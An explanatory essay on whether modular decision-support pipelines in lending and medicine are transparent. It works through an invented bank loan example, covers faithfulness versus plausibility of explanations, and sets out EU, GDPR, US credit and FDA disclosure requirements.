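# Transparency and interpretability of modular decision-support pipelines in high-stakes domains

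## What is a modular decision-support pipeline, and what does transparency mean?

A decision-support system is software that recommends or informs a decision that a person or institution makes. Doctors, lenders and courts use such systems. For example, a program estimates how likely a patient is to develop dementia, or a borrower to default, and a person then decides what to do. Many of these systems are pipelines, which are chains of separate parts where each part uses the output of earlier ones. A module is a part with a stated job and a defined input and output. An intermediate output is what one module passes to the next, such as a risk estimate or a list of findings from a scan.

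Modular pipelines are practical for engineers, who can repair or replace one module and leave the rest alone. Makers of pipelines often also claim that the structure makes the system transparent. *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case from the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. One module looks up past treatment plans that resemble the new one, another checks the radiation doses against the limits in the treatment protocol, and a large language model writes up the findings. The paper calls the resulting evaluations "highly interpretable" and refers to "glass-box" decision support. People in the field use these terms in quite different ways, so whether a modular pipeline deserves them depends on the definition.

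### One loan application, four modules

An invented example illustrates most of the definitions. A baker asks her bank for €10,000 to replace an oven, and the bank runs her application through four modules.

The first module reads six months of the applicant's account statements and extracts a few facts: income of €2,600 a month, two late payments and nineteen days overdrawn. The second, a repayment predictor, uses those facts to estimate a 70% chance that she repays €10,000 in full and an 88% chance that she repays €6,000. The third is a rule that weighs the interests of the bank, the applicant and the regulator. It gives each option a score between 0 and 1 for each party, multiplies the scores by fixed weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and adds them up. The smaller loan scores 0.7 for the bank, 0.6 for the applicant and 0.7 for the regulator, which makes 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.67. The full loan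 comes to 0.62 and refusal to 0.26. The fourth module is a screen that shows the loan officer a recommendation to offer €6,000 and gives two late payments as the reason.

Decisions like this one are high-stakes. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) uses the term for situations where a model's errors can have severe consequences, such as those in healthcare and law. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) also classify lending as high-stakes because a lender's decision affects whether someone can buy a house or start a business. They contrast lending with direct marketing and financial trading, where a firm can act on a model's output without having to explain its decisions.

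### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency is a person's ability to get the true information they need about a system for a particular purpose. The same pipeline can therefore be transparent to the bank's model checker but opaque to the baker, who needs different information and has less access to it.

Interpretability, a narrower concept than transparency, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. A scoring formula might be simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, but the baker can't see how it works if the bank keeps it secret. Chen and colleagues point out that the credit rating agencies' actual calculations are proprietary.

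The literature uses "interpretability" and related terms loosely. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, uses "interpretability" only for a user's understanding of why the system produced a particular output, and "understandability" for an understanding of how the system works in general. A clinician responding to an intensive-care alarm may need interpretability immediately, while someone evaluating the system offline needs understandability. Other authors treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

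There are two broad ways to explain a model. The first is to make it interpretable by design, so that people can read its computation directly. Examples are a short list of if-then rules and, at least by intention, a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. The second is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain an output after the model has produced it. Two common methods are SHAP, which splits a prediction into contributions from each input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single case.

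Ordinary borrowers already receive post-hoc explanations of their credit scores. Chen and colleagues describe a borrower who sees praise for keeping her credit usage under 30% and a warning that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Both messages may well be true of the underlying formula, but without the formula she cannot tell how one trades off against the other, or whether to open more accounts. An earlier paper on the credit model that Chen and colleagues propose, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), raises the more general concern that an explanation will sometimes be wrong unless it agrees with the model everywhere.

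### Faithfulness against plausibility

The loan officer would probably accept the reason on the screen, since two late payments sound like a sensible ground for caution, even if they barely affected the prediction. Suppose someone deletes the late payments from the baker's record and reruns the predictor, and the chance of full repayment rises from 70% to 71%. Deleting the nineteen overdrawn days instead raises it to 85%. On this evidence, the late payments had very little to do with the result.

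The reason on the screen was plausible but unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or intermediate output reflects what actually produced the result. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces its reader, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. An explanation can be both faithful and plausible, but a reader sees only how plausible it is.

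Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the danger with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome, worse than no explanation at all. They conclude that human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, because people rate how convincing it is, and they would not need the explanation if they already understood the model well enough to check it.

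Jacovi and Goldberg's warning also covers models that are interpretable by design. They say that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is the attention mechanism, the component of a language model that weights some words of the input above others. Researchers at first thought those weights showed directly why the model produced its output, but later work cast doubt on that. They also think it unhelpful to ask for perfect faithfulness, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

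Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps match too. A rule of thumb such as "anyone with two late payments gets a smaller loan" might reproduce most of the bank's recommendations even though the predictor relies almost entirely on overdrafts. The rule would then have behavioural faithfulness without explanatory faithfulness.

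### Three senses in which a model can be transparent

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) is the most widely used analysis of what makes a model itself transparent. Lipton found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties, often without defining it, and he distinguished three of them.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and the model's parameters to the output in reasonable time. The loan officer can do this for the balancing rule, which needs three multiplications and a sum per option. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees (charts of yes/no questions) are not interpretable by nature, since any of them can grow too large for a person to follow. A compact neural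 network may then be easier to follow.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intelligible meaning. Lipton notes that this rules out models whose inputs are heavily engineered or anonymous, and that even a weight that seems easy to interpret can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

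Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep networks. The term's meaning has since changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three headings, applies algorithmic transparency to models whose mathematical path from input to output is fully open. This is a property of the finished model rather than of its training.

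Makers who call a pipeline transparent because it has modules are roughly appealing to decomposability, but they usually apply it to whole modules rather than to the calculations inside them. The officer can understand the output "Chance of full repayment: 70%" without knowing how the predictor calculated it, and Lipton's condition applies to those calculations. Lipton also points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. The reasons a loan officer gives for a decision are post-hoc too.

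### Modular and readable are separate properties

Discussions of decision-support pipelines conflate whether a system has several parts with whether a person can read its computation. Lending has real examples of every combination of the two.

Chen and colleagues built a credit model with several readable parts. It sorts 23 features of a loan application into named groups, or subscales. According to *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) computes a risk for each subscale, and a final logistic regression combines those risks into one. The arithmetic is visible at every step. For instance, an applicant with an "external risk estimate" of 33 gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points for that feature. Each subscale has a stated job and a named output, which is enough to make it a module,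 though the whole could also be called a single model with compartments.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) also propose a modular lending system, which balances the preferences of a bank, an applicant and a regulator much as the baker's pipeline does. They say it enhances transparency. In their lending experiment, however, the module that predicts repayment and those that estimate each party's preferences are random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. A person can inspect the formula that sets the compromise, but its inputs come from models too large for a person to follow.

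Lipton's example of a readable undivided model is the logistic regression that the credit-scoring company FICO has said it trains, citing interpretability as a motive. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) presents a system at the other extreme, nuFormer, at the digital bank Nubank. It combines a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, with a second network for tabular data. The two are trained together as one model, from raw transactions to the risk of default. The system serves over 100 million users.

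| | A person can read the computation | A person cannot read the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Several modules | Subscale credit model of Chen and colleagues | Lending framework of Vineis and colleagues, with random forests as modules |
| One undivided model | FICO's logistic regression, as Lipton reports it | nuFormer, from Braithwaite and colleagues |

Some systems don't fit neatly into one category. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model from the financial company Revolut that condenses a customer's banking history into an embedding, a list of learned numbers. A simple linear model on top of the embedding performs well on tasks such as credit scoring. Anyone can read the linear model's weights, but the numbers they multiply don't correspond to anything we can name, so the model fails Lipton's test of decomposability even though it looks simple.

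Opaque models do perform better in at least some of these cases. Braithwaite and colleagues describe the older practice, in which analysts condense transactions into features by hand, as "relatively interpretable", but say it is laborious and loses information. They report that nuFormer improved AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above those who repay, by a relative 1.25%. This is consistent with the view in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* that interpretable models can match opaque ones on tabular data, since the gain came from raw sequences and free text.

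### Three forms of the claim

Developers who say their pipeline is transparent because it is modular could be making at least three promises to users, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest claim is that people can see the parts. The loan officer can open the application and find the extracted facts, the 70% and the 0.67. This is useful because if the first module misread a statement and recorded a late payment that never happened, someone who knows the baker's account could catch the error. Demonstrating the software is enough to establish this claim.

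Faithfulness is a stronger claim than visibility, because it means that the parts truly explain the result, and a pipeline with visible parts can still lack it. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied a chain in which one model predicts whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. An attribution method then divides the credit for the prediction among the types of evidence, and a language model writes the report. Real patients often lack the expensive tests, so the system has to work around the gaps, often with stand-in values. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records and hid up to four types of evidence from the model in every combination. Depending on how the system handled the gaps, 12% to 23% of the credit went to evidence that the model had never received.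 This credit is arguably accurate about the model, because a stand-in value does enter the computation, but it could mislead a clinician about the patient by reporting that a brain scan supports the prognosis when nobody took one.

Gauderis and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such problems. They argue that if a system is divided into parts poorly, even a perfect description of each part will not explain the whole. Their argument is about the insides of neural networks, but it seems to apply to pipelines too. A bank's engineers choose the boundaries between modules to suit their own work, and those boundaries may not match the steps by which the decision is made.

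The most ambitious claim is that seeing the parts helps someone do their job, for example by helping the officer catch more bad recommendations or the baker learn what to contest. Only a study of people at work can show that, and even a positive result would not establish that what they see is faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

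Cui and colleagues tested their radiotherapy system on 62 held-out treatment plans. They compared the figures in the language model's summaries with those from the retrieval and constraint-checking modules run on their own, and found 100% agreement. This is good evidence that the summaries report the intermediate outputs correctly and, because they contain little else, some evidence that they are faithful. The experiment did not measure whether radiation oncologists judge plans better with the system than without it. Cui and colleagues leave that to future studies, as do Vineis and colleagues for their lending framework.

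## Who needs to see what, and what does the law require?

Transparency is relative to a person and a purpose, so the same fact can be enough for one use and too little for another. If the bank shows the baker the figure of nineteen overdrawn days, she can check it against her statements and her memory of those months. The loan officer can read the same figure but is less likely to notice if it is wrong. If the baker wants to qualify for a bigger loan next year, rather than correct her record, she also needs to know how much the figure counted in the decision.

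### Sorting people by what they know and what they want

Designers usually sort their audience by expertise ("novice", "expert") or by role ("developer", "consumer"). Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that both schemes confuse what a person knows with what that person needs. A doctor uses a diagnostic model to decide which treatment to prescribe, and the patient uses it to decide whether to accept that treatment. Both are "consumers" of the model, but they probably need different explanations.

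Their alternative describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge comes in three kinds: formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (how to use the tools, learned by practice) and personal (lived experience and values). Each kind can concern machine learning, the data domain, such as medicine or lending, or the "milieu", meaning the surroundings and society in which people use the system. The loan officer has plenty of instrumental knowledge of lending and perhaps none of machine learning. The baker may have no formal knowledge of either, but she has personal knowledge that nobody at the bank shares. She might know that her account was overdrawn because a wedding customer paid late.

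Suresh and colleagues divide needs into two long-term goals (understanding the model and trusting it), seven objectives and five concrete tasks. The objectives range from debugging the model to contesting a decision. One task can serve several objectives. For example, checking how reliable a single prediction is helps the officer decide how much weight to give it and gives the baker evidence if she wants to object.

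To test the framework, they used it to code 58 papers on interpretability systems and their users, and found that it could describe the people and needs in them consistently. People with instrumental knowledge of machine learning, such as data scientists, appeared in 23 of the papers, and people with formal knowledge of it appeared in 15. The consistency is evidence that the vocabulary fits the literature, but not that systems designed with it serve anyone better.

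Suresh and colleagues would also call an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it left out the social history behind the data, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often along racial lines. None of the baker's four modules contains such history, so someone would have to research it and write it down.

Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, also group people by role but include more of them. Their four groups are experts inside the organisation, direct recipients of a decision, indirect recipients, and regulators. Indirect recipients, who are easy to forget, include a loan applicant's business partners, the insurer that pays for a wrongly diagnosed patient's treatment, and the community a released defendant returns to.

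Nakao and Yokota distinguish IT experts from domain experts within the organisation, and note that some domain experts never meet a customer. Another department uses these experts' work, so their reasons have to make sense to colleagues in a different specialism. A bank was therefore already a kind of pipeline before it bought any software, and its departments face the same problem of handing over reasons along with results.

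Nakao and Yokota recommend statistical explanations for IT experts and natural language for domain experts. This division seems too coarse, at least for medicine. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians used their experience with other medical technology to reason about an AI system's uncertainty. Nakao and Yokota are more convincing when they report their own workshops on loan decisions. Only the data scientists wanted information on sensitive attributes such as race or gender, while the loan officers wanted a way to tell the data scientists about "questionable" attributes that should play no part in a decision.

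### Five jobs, five sets of questions

Suresh and colleagues would object, with some reason, to a table arranged by role, because an officer who reports a misread bank statement is briefly doing a developer's work. The rows below are therefore best read as jobs that people can move between. The last column applies each job to the baker's pipeline.

| Job | Main question | Information that answers it | What the four modules show |
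|---|---|---|---|
| Professional user (loan officer, doctor) | Should I follow this recommendation in this case? | The facts used, any missing data, the system's uncertainty and its error rate on similar cases | The facts and the 70%, but no error rates |
| Affected person (applicant, patient) | Why did I get this result, and what can I correct or change? | The facts about her, how much each one mattered, what would have changed the result and how to object | The facts, if the bank gives her access, but not how much each mattered |
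| Operating institution (bank, hospital) | Can we rely on this system and answer for its decisions? | Intended use, known limits, accuracy for different groups and records of how staff use the advice | Very little |
| Developer | Which part caused this error? | Inputs and outputs of every module over many cases, plus test results for each | A good deal, if someone keeps the logs |
| Auditor or regulator | Does the system obey the law and treat groups fairly? | Documentation, past decisions, sensitive attributes and permission to run tests | The structure, which tells the auditor where to start testing |

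The modules are most useful to the developer. This matches an earlier interview study, cited by Suresh and colleagues, which found that many organisations say they want to use explanation methods to give users insight into their systems, but only developers end up using the methods.

### When one person's transparency is another's problem

An auditor who is looking for discrimination may want thousands of past decisions and the output of every module. That much information would overwhelm a patient, and it could overwhelm professionals too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of clinical software put the most decision-relevant information first and offer further detail as appropriate (transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, 2026).

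Showing information in layers helps with the amount of information, but people may also want different facts because they have different things at stake. Nakao and Yokota give the example of a system that predicts reoffending. The judge wants it to be as accurate as possible overall. The defendant cares most about false positives, the cases in which the system wrongly marks someone as likely to reoffend. (Nakao and Yokota write that defendants want to "maximize" that rate, which is evidently a slip.) The defendant therefore needs the false positive rate, which can't be worked out from overall accuracy alone.

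Privacy is a harder limit, because the most helpful explanation sometimes consists of other people's data. The past treatment plans that Cui and colleagues' radiotherapy system retrieves can be useful to a doctor, but showing them to a patient would reveal other patients' treatment unless the hospital had removed everything that could identify those patients. Explanations by example, which Suresh and colleagues suggest so that people can "see themselves" in the data, raise the same problem. So do explanations for indirect recipients. The baker's business partner has a real interest in the loan decision but no obvious claim to read her bank statements.

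A bank can protect its trade secrets and still disclose some information about its model. It can let a regulator examine the model in confidence, and it can tell the baker which facts lowered her score without giving her the formula. Nakao and Yokota think that a bank, unlike a public body, might not have to consider indirect recipients at all because of trade secrecy. That goes too far if it means that trade secrecy justifies withholding information from everyone.

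The remaining worry is that applicants will game the measurements they know about. Suppose the bank announces that overdrawn days count heavily. The baker might start to keep a cushion in her account, which could make her a safer borrower, or she might move her shortfalls to an account at another bank, which only hides them. The bank's case for withholding a detail is strongest when applicants can change the measurement without changing the risk, and weak when they can improve it only by repaying debts on time. The risk of gaming doesn't justify withholding the detail from auditors, because they aren't applying for loans.

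### The AI Act: information for the bank, oversight by its staff

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including employment, education and, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, credit assessment. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the one for medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. The baker's bank is a deployer, and also a provider if it built the pipeline itself.

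Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The provider must also supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers, according to RGPD's *Article 13*. They must cover matters such as the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm.

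Publishing the modules would partly satisfy Article 13. An officer who knows that 0.67 is a weighted sum of three parties' scores can interpret it better than one who sees only the number. But establishing the system's accuracy and limits requires testing, and even a detailed list of modules doesn't contain test results. The information Article 13 requires also goes to the bank, not the baker.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Visible modules may help them interpret the output, but experiments are needed to test whether they help anyone resist a bad recommendation. Overseers also need the authority to reject a recommendation, which visible modules can't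 give them. A bank that displayed all four modules but penalised officers for departing from the recommendation would still lack human oversight.

None of these duties applies yet. Legislators had set 2 August 2026 as the main starting date, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Which systems count as high-risk is still partly unsettled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue final ones.

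Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. If the baker's bank starts using its pipeline in 2027 and doesn't change the design, the duties in Articles 13 and 14 might never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

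### Article 86: an explanation for the affected person

Article 86 gives the baker her own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers people subject to a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect them similarly strongly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

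The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and it excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the road traffic, water supply and gas supply systems listed in Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*. It usually does not cover a patient whose hospital uses AI to read scans, because such software is high-risk through Annex I, but Annex III does include systems for emergency triage.

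The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The Article 86 right is in Chapter IX, so by the letter of the law it already applies. But it depends on the category of high-risk systems, and the Chapter III rules that define this category don't apply to Annex III systems until December 2027. Article 113 doesn't cover how the right works in the meantime. The exemption for older systems covers the whole regulation, so its wording may also remove the Article 86 right for those systems.

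Deployers will have to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* places this duty in Article 26, which is in the postponed part of the Act. So until the end of 2027, the baker may have a right to ask about the pipeline while no one is required under the AI Act to tell her it exists.

A printout of the modules would only partly answer the baker's request, because Article 86 covers the system's role in the decision as well as the system itself. She would also need to know whether the officer considered anything beyond the screen, and only the bank can tell her that. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must also enable people to challenge a decision effectively. This is an advocate's reading, and the article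 itself does not mention challenging a decision, but it would give people a way to judge whether an explanation is "meaningful".

### What the data protection right already gives

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides it to some extent, because Article 15(1)(h) gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, warns that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

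Those are decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious effects. The baker's case may be one of them even if a loan officer makes the final choice. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear how far this extends to a score that passes between two modules inside one bank.

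In February 2025, the Court explained what the right contains in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court thought it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

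A bank that sent the baker a complete account of its four modules could fail the test because the account was complete. It would come closer to passing if it told her that without the nineteen overdrawn days her estimated chance of repaying in full would have been 85% instead of 70%, and said whether that would have changed the offer. The words "actually applied" also rule out passing on the unfaithful reason from the officer's screen.

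Under the same judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

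Regulators have separate routes to information. Under Article 77 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can demand it from the provider or deployer. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems itself, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and can order their operators to give access to the system and explain it. An auditor with such powers could test modules that the bank never shows to a customer.

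### US lenders must give the principal reasons

American law requires less explanation than the GDPR, but the explanation must be accurate. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

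Regulation B thus comes close to requiring a weak form of faithfulness. If the baker lived in Ohio and the bank refused her outright, "two late payments" would be a risky reason to give there too. The lender also can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which is the kind of answer a modular system produces most easily. It has to identify the facts behind the score, and in a pipeline that may mean tracing a result through several modules.

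The rule has a gap. Under Regulation B, an offer of a smaller loan doesn't count as a refusal if the applicant accepts it, so the bank doesn't have to give reasons. If the baker takes the €6,000, the bank doesn't have to tell her about the overdrafts.

### The FDA's test for clinical software

In US healthcare, makers of decision-support software can avoid much regulation if they help doctors see the basis for its recommendations. Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. This guidance isn't binding, but makers have good reason to follow it. To qualify for the exclusion, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's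 judgement without replacing it. Fourth, the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software.

For that fourth criterion, the guidance in the Innolitics transcript recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The description should include the results of clinical studies and the data used, so that a doctor can judge whether the patients in the data resemble her own. The FDA expects adequate background information in plain language even if the software is complex or proprietary.

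It also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. This would at least warn a doctor when an explanation cites evidence the model never received, as in Kamalov's dementia study.

A maker that published its modules would therefore meet some of these recommendations, particularly if the pipeline matched a patient's record to a practice guideline that the doctor already knew. The maker would still need to provide the validation results and describe the data. The FDA doesn't insist on a readable model. A maker can summarise its approach in general terms, at a level of detail that suits the user, even if that approach is statistical modelling or machine learning.

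The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may escape device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. An intensive-care pipeline could therefore display every module and still fail the criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the agency for not making clear when a decision is "time critical".

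The kind of input matters too. Software that drafts a report with a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings may avoid device regulation, according to an example that Innolitics reproduces. If the software also analyses the image to produce those findings, it remains a device, however clearly it shows its steps. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device as well. The fourth criterion concerns whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, and a patient who wants to see that basis has to ask the doctor.

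## Can a pipeline that balances several parties show how it chose?

A credit model can estimate whether a borrower will repay, but someone still has to decide how much the bank's profit, the borrower's needs and the public interest should count. The baker's bank does this with a weighted sum. Vineis and colleagues developed a more general method, which they call an "interpretable tool". Their method is a good test of the claim that modules make a decision traceable, because its last step is a short formula that anyone can check.

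### From a prediction to a recommendation

The framework starts with an outcome predictor, f. Given the facts of a case, x, it estimates the probability of each outcome o under each action a that the decision-maker could take. In the lending version the actions are to grant the loan, grant a lower amount or refuse, and the outcomes are full, partial or no repayment. Each party i also has a reward model, qᵢ, which estimates how much that party would value each outcome of each action. The framework multiplies every reward by the probability of its outcome and adds up the results:

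E[Rᵢ(a | x)] = Σₒ P(o | x, a) × qᵢ(x, a, o)

This sum is party i's expected reward from action a. A compromise rule then turns all the parties' expected rewards into one recommended action.

In an invented example, a florist asks the baker's bank for €10,000 to buy a delivery van, and the bank could offer her €6,000 instead. For the full loan, the predictor gives a 70% chance of full repayment, 20% of partial repayment and 10% of none. The bank's reward model assigns those outcomes rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the bank's expected reward is 0.63 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.68. Repeating this calculation for every party and action fills in the table.

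| Action | Bank | Applicant | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Smaller loan | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The bank and the florist do best with the full loan, the regulator does best with the smaller one, and none of them wants a refusal.

### The same numbers give different loans

Vineis and colleagues don't commit themselves to one compromise rule. They offer several from economics and bargaining theory, and these disagree about the florist.

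| Rule | What it compares | Full loan | Smaller loan | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The lowest reward any party gets | 0.52 | 0.55 | Smaller loan |
| Nash social welfare | The product of the rewards | 0.276 | 0.234 | Full loan |
| Nash bargaining | The product of each party's gain over having no deal | 0.031 | 0.042 | Smaller loan |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The smallest share of its possible gain that any party gets | 0.38 | 0.66 | Smaller loan |
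| Compromise programming, equal weights | The distance from every party's ideal (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.25 | Full loan |

The framework's sixth rule, proportional fairness, adds the logarithms of the rewards, so it always agrees with the product.

The two Nash rules differ only in whether they subtract what each party would get without a deal. If "no deal" means the loan is refused, the regulator gets 0.40 without a deal, so the full loan adds only 0.12 while the smaller loan adds 0.32. That subtraction costs the florist €4,000. Someone has to decide that refusal is the right starting point, because nothing in the formula justifies that choice.

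This is true of such rules in general. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes the standard point from welfare economics that any specific formula for combining people's utilities requires a value judgement. It is useful for a bank to disclose that judgement by disclosing its rule, but the florist may still want to know why the bank made that judgement.

Maximin also needs the parties' rewards to share a unit, since it compares the florist's 0.55 with the regulator's 0.52. Suppose the bank multiplied all three of the regulator's rewards by 1.1. The regulator's order of preference and the relative sizes of its rewards would stay the same. But the full loan's lowest reward would rise from 0.52 to 0.572, above the smaller loan's 0.55, and maximin would recommend the full loan. The product rule's recommendation wouldn't change, because every product would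 grow by the same 10%. I doubt many loan officers would guess that their recommendation could depend on the units in which someone measured a regulator's satisfaction, so the documentation should record who set the scale and how.

### An error that nobody can see on the screen

The florist's expected reward of 0.55 for the smaller loan combines the outputs of two models. The predictor gives that loan an 80% chance of full repayment, 10% of partial repayment and 10% of none, and her reward model assigns those outcomes 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, so the weighted sum is 0.48 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.55. But €6,000 may not buy a van big enough for wedding flowers. If a repaid smaller loan is worth 0.55 to her instead of 0.60, her expected reward falls to 0.51, below the full loan's 0.52, and maximin switches to the full loan.

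Nothing on the screen would reveal the error. The officer sees 0.55, checks that it is the lowest number in its row, compares it with 0.52 and finds the arithmetic correct. The florist could spot the error, but only if someone asked her what the smaller loan was worth to her.

The bank could at least show that the result was close. Under maximin, the smaller loan comes out ahead by 0.03, so the result would reverse if the florist's and regulator's numbers were each off by just over 0.015 in opposite directions. The pipeline could run this check on every case.

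The latest version of the framework, from November 2025, includes a related "robustness certificate". Vineis and colleagues suppose that some parties' expected rewards are wrong by up to δ, and they prove a lower limit on a rule's overall score. The limit falls as δ grows, and it falls faster when the score is more sensitive to those parties' rewards. It also depends on constants for each rule, which they leave as symbols, so a bank can't yet calculate the limit. The score summarises a rule's performance over many cases, so a rule could stay above the limit and still give the florist the wrong loan.

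The change from 0.55 to 0.51 could also be deliberate. If the bank let the florist state her own rewards, she could get the full loan by understating how much she valued the smaller one. Vineis and colleagues assume that parties report their preferences honestly and leave strategic behaviour to future work.

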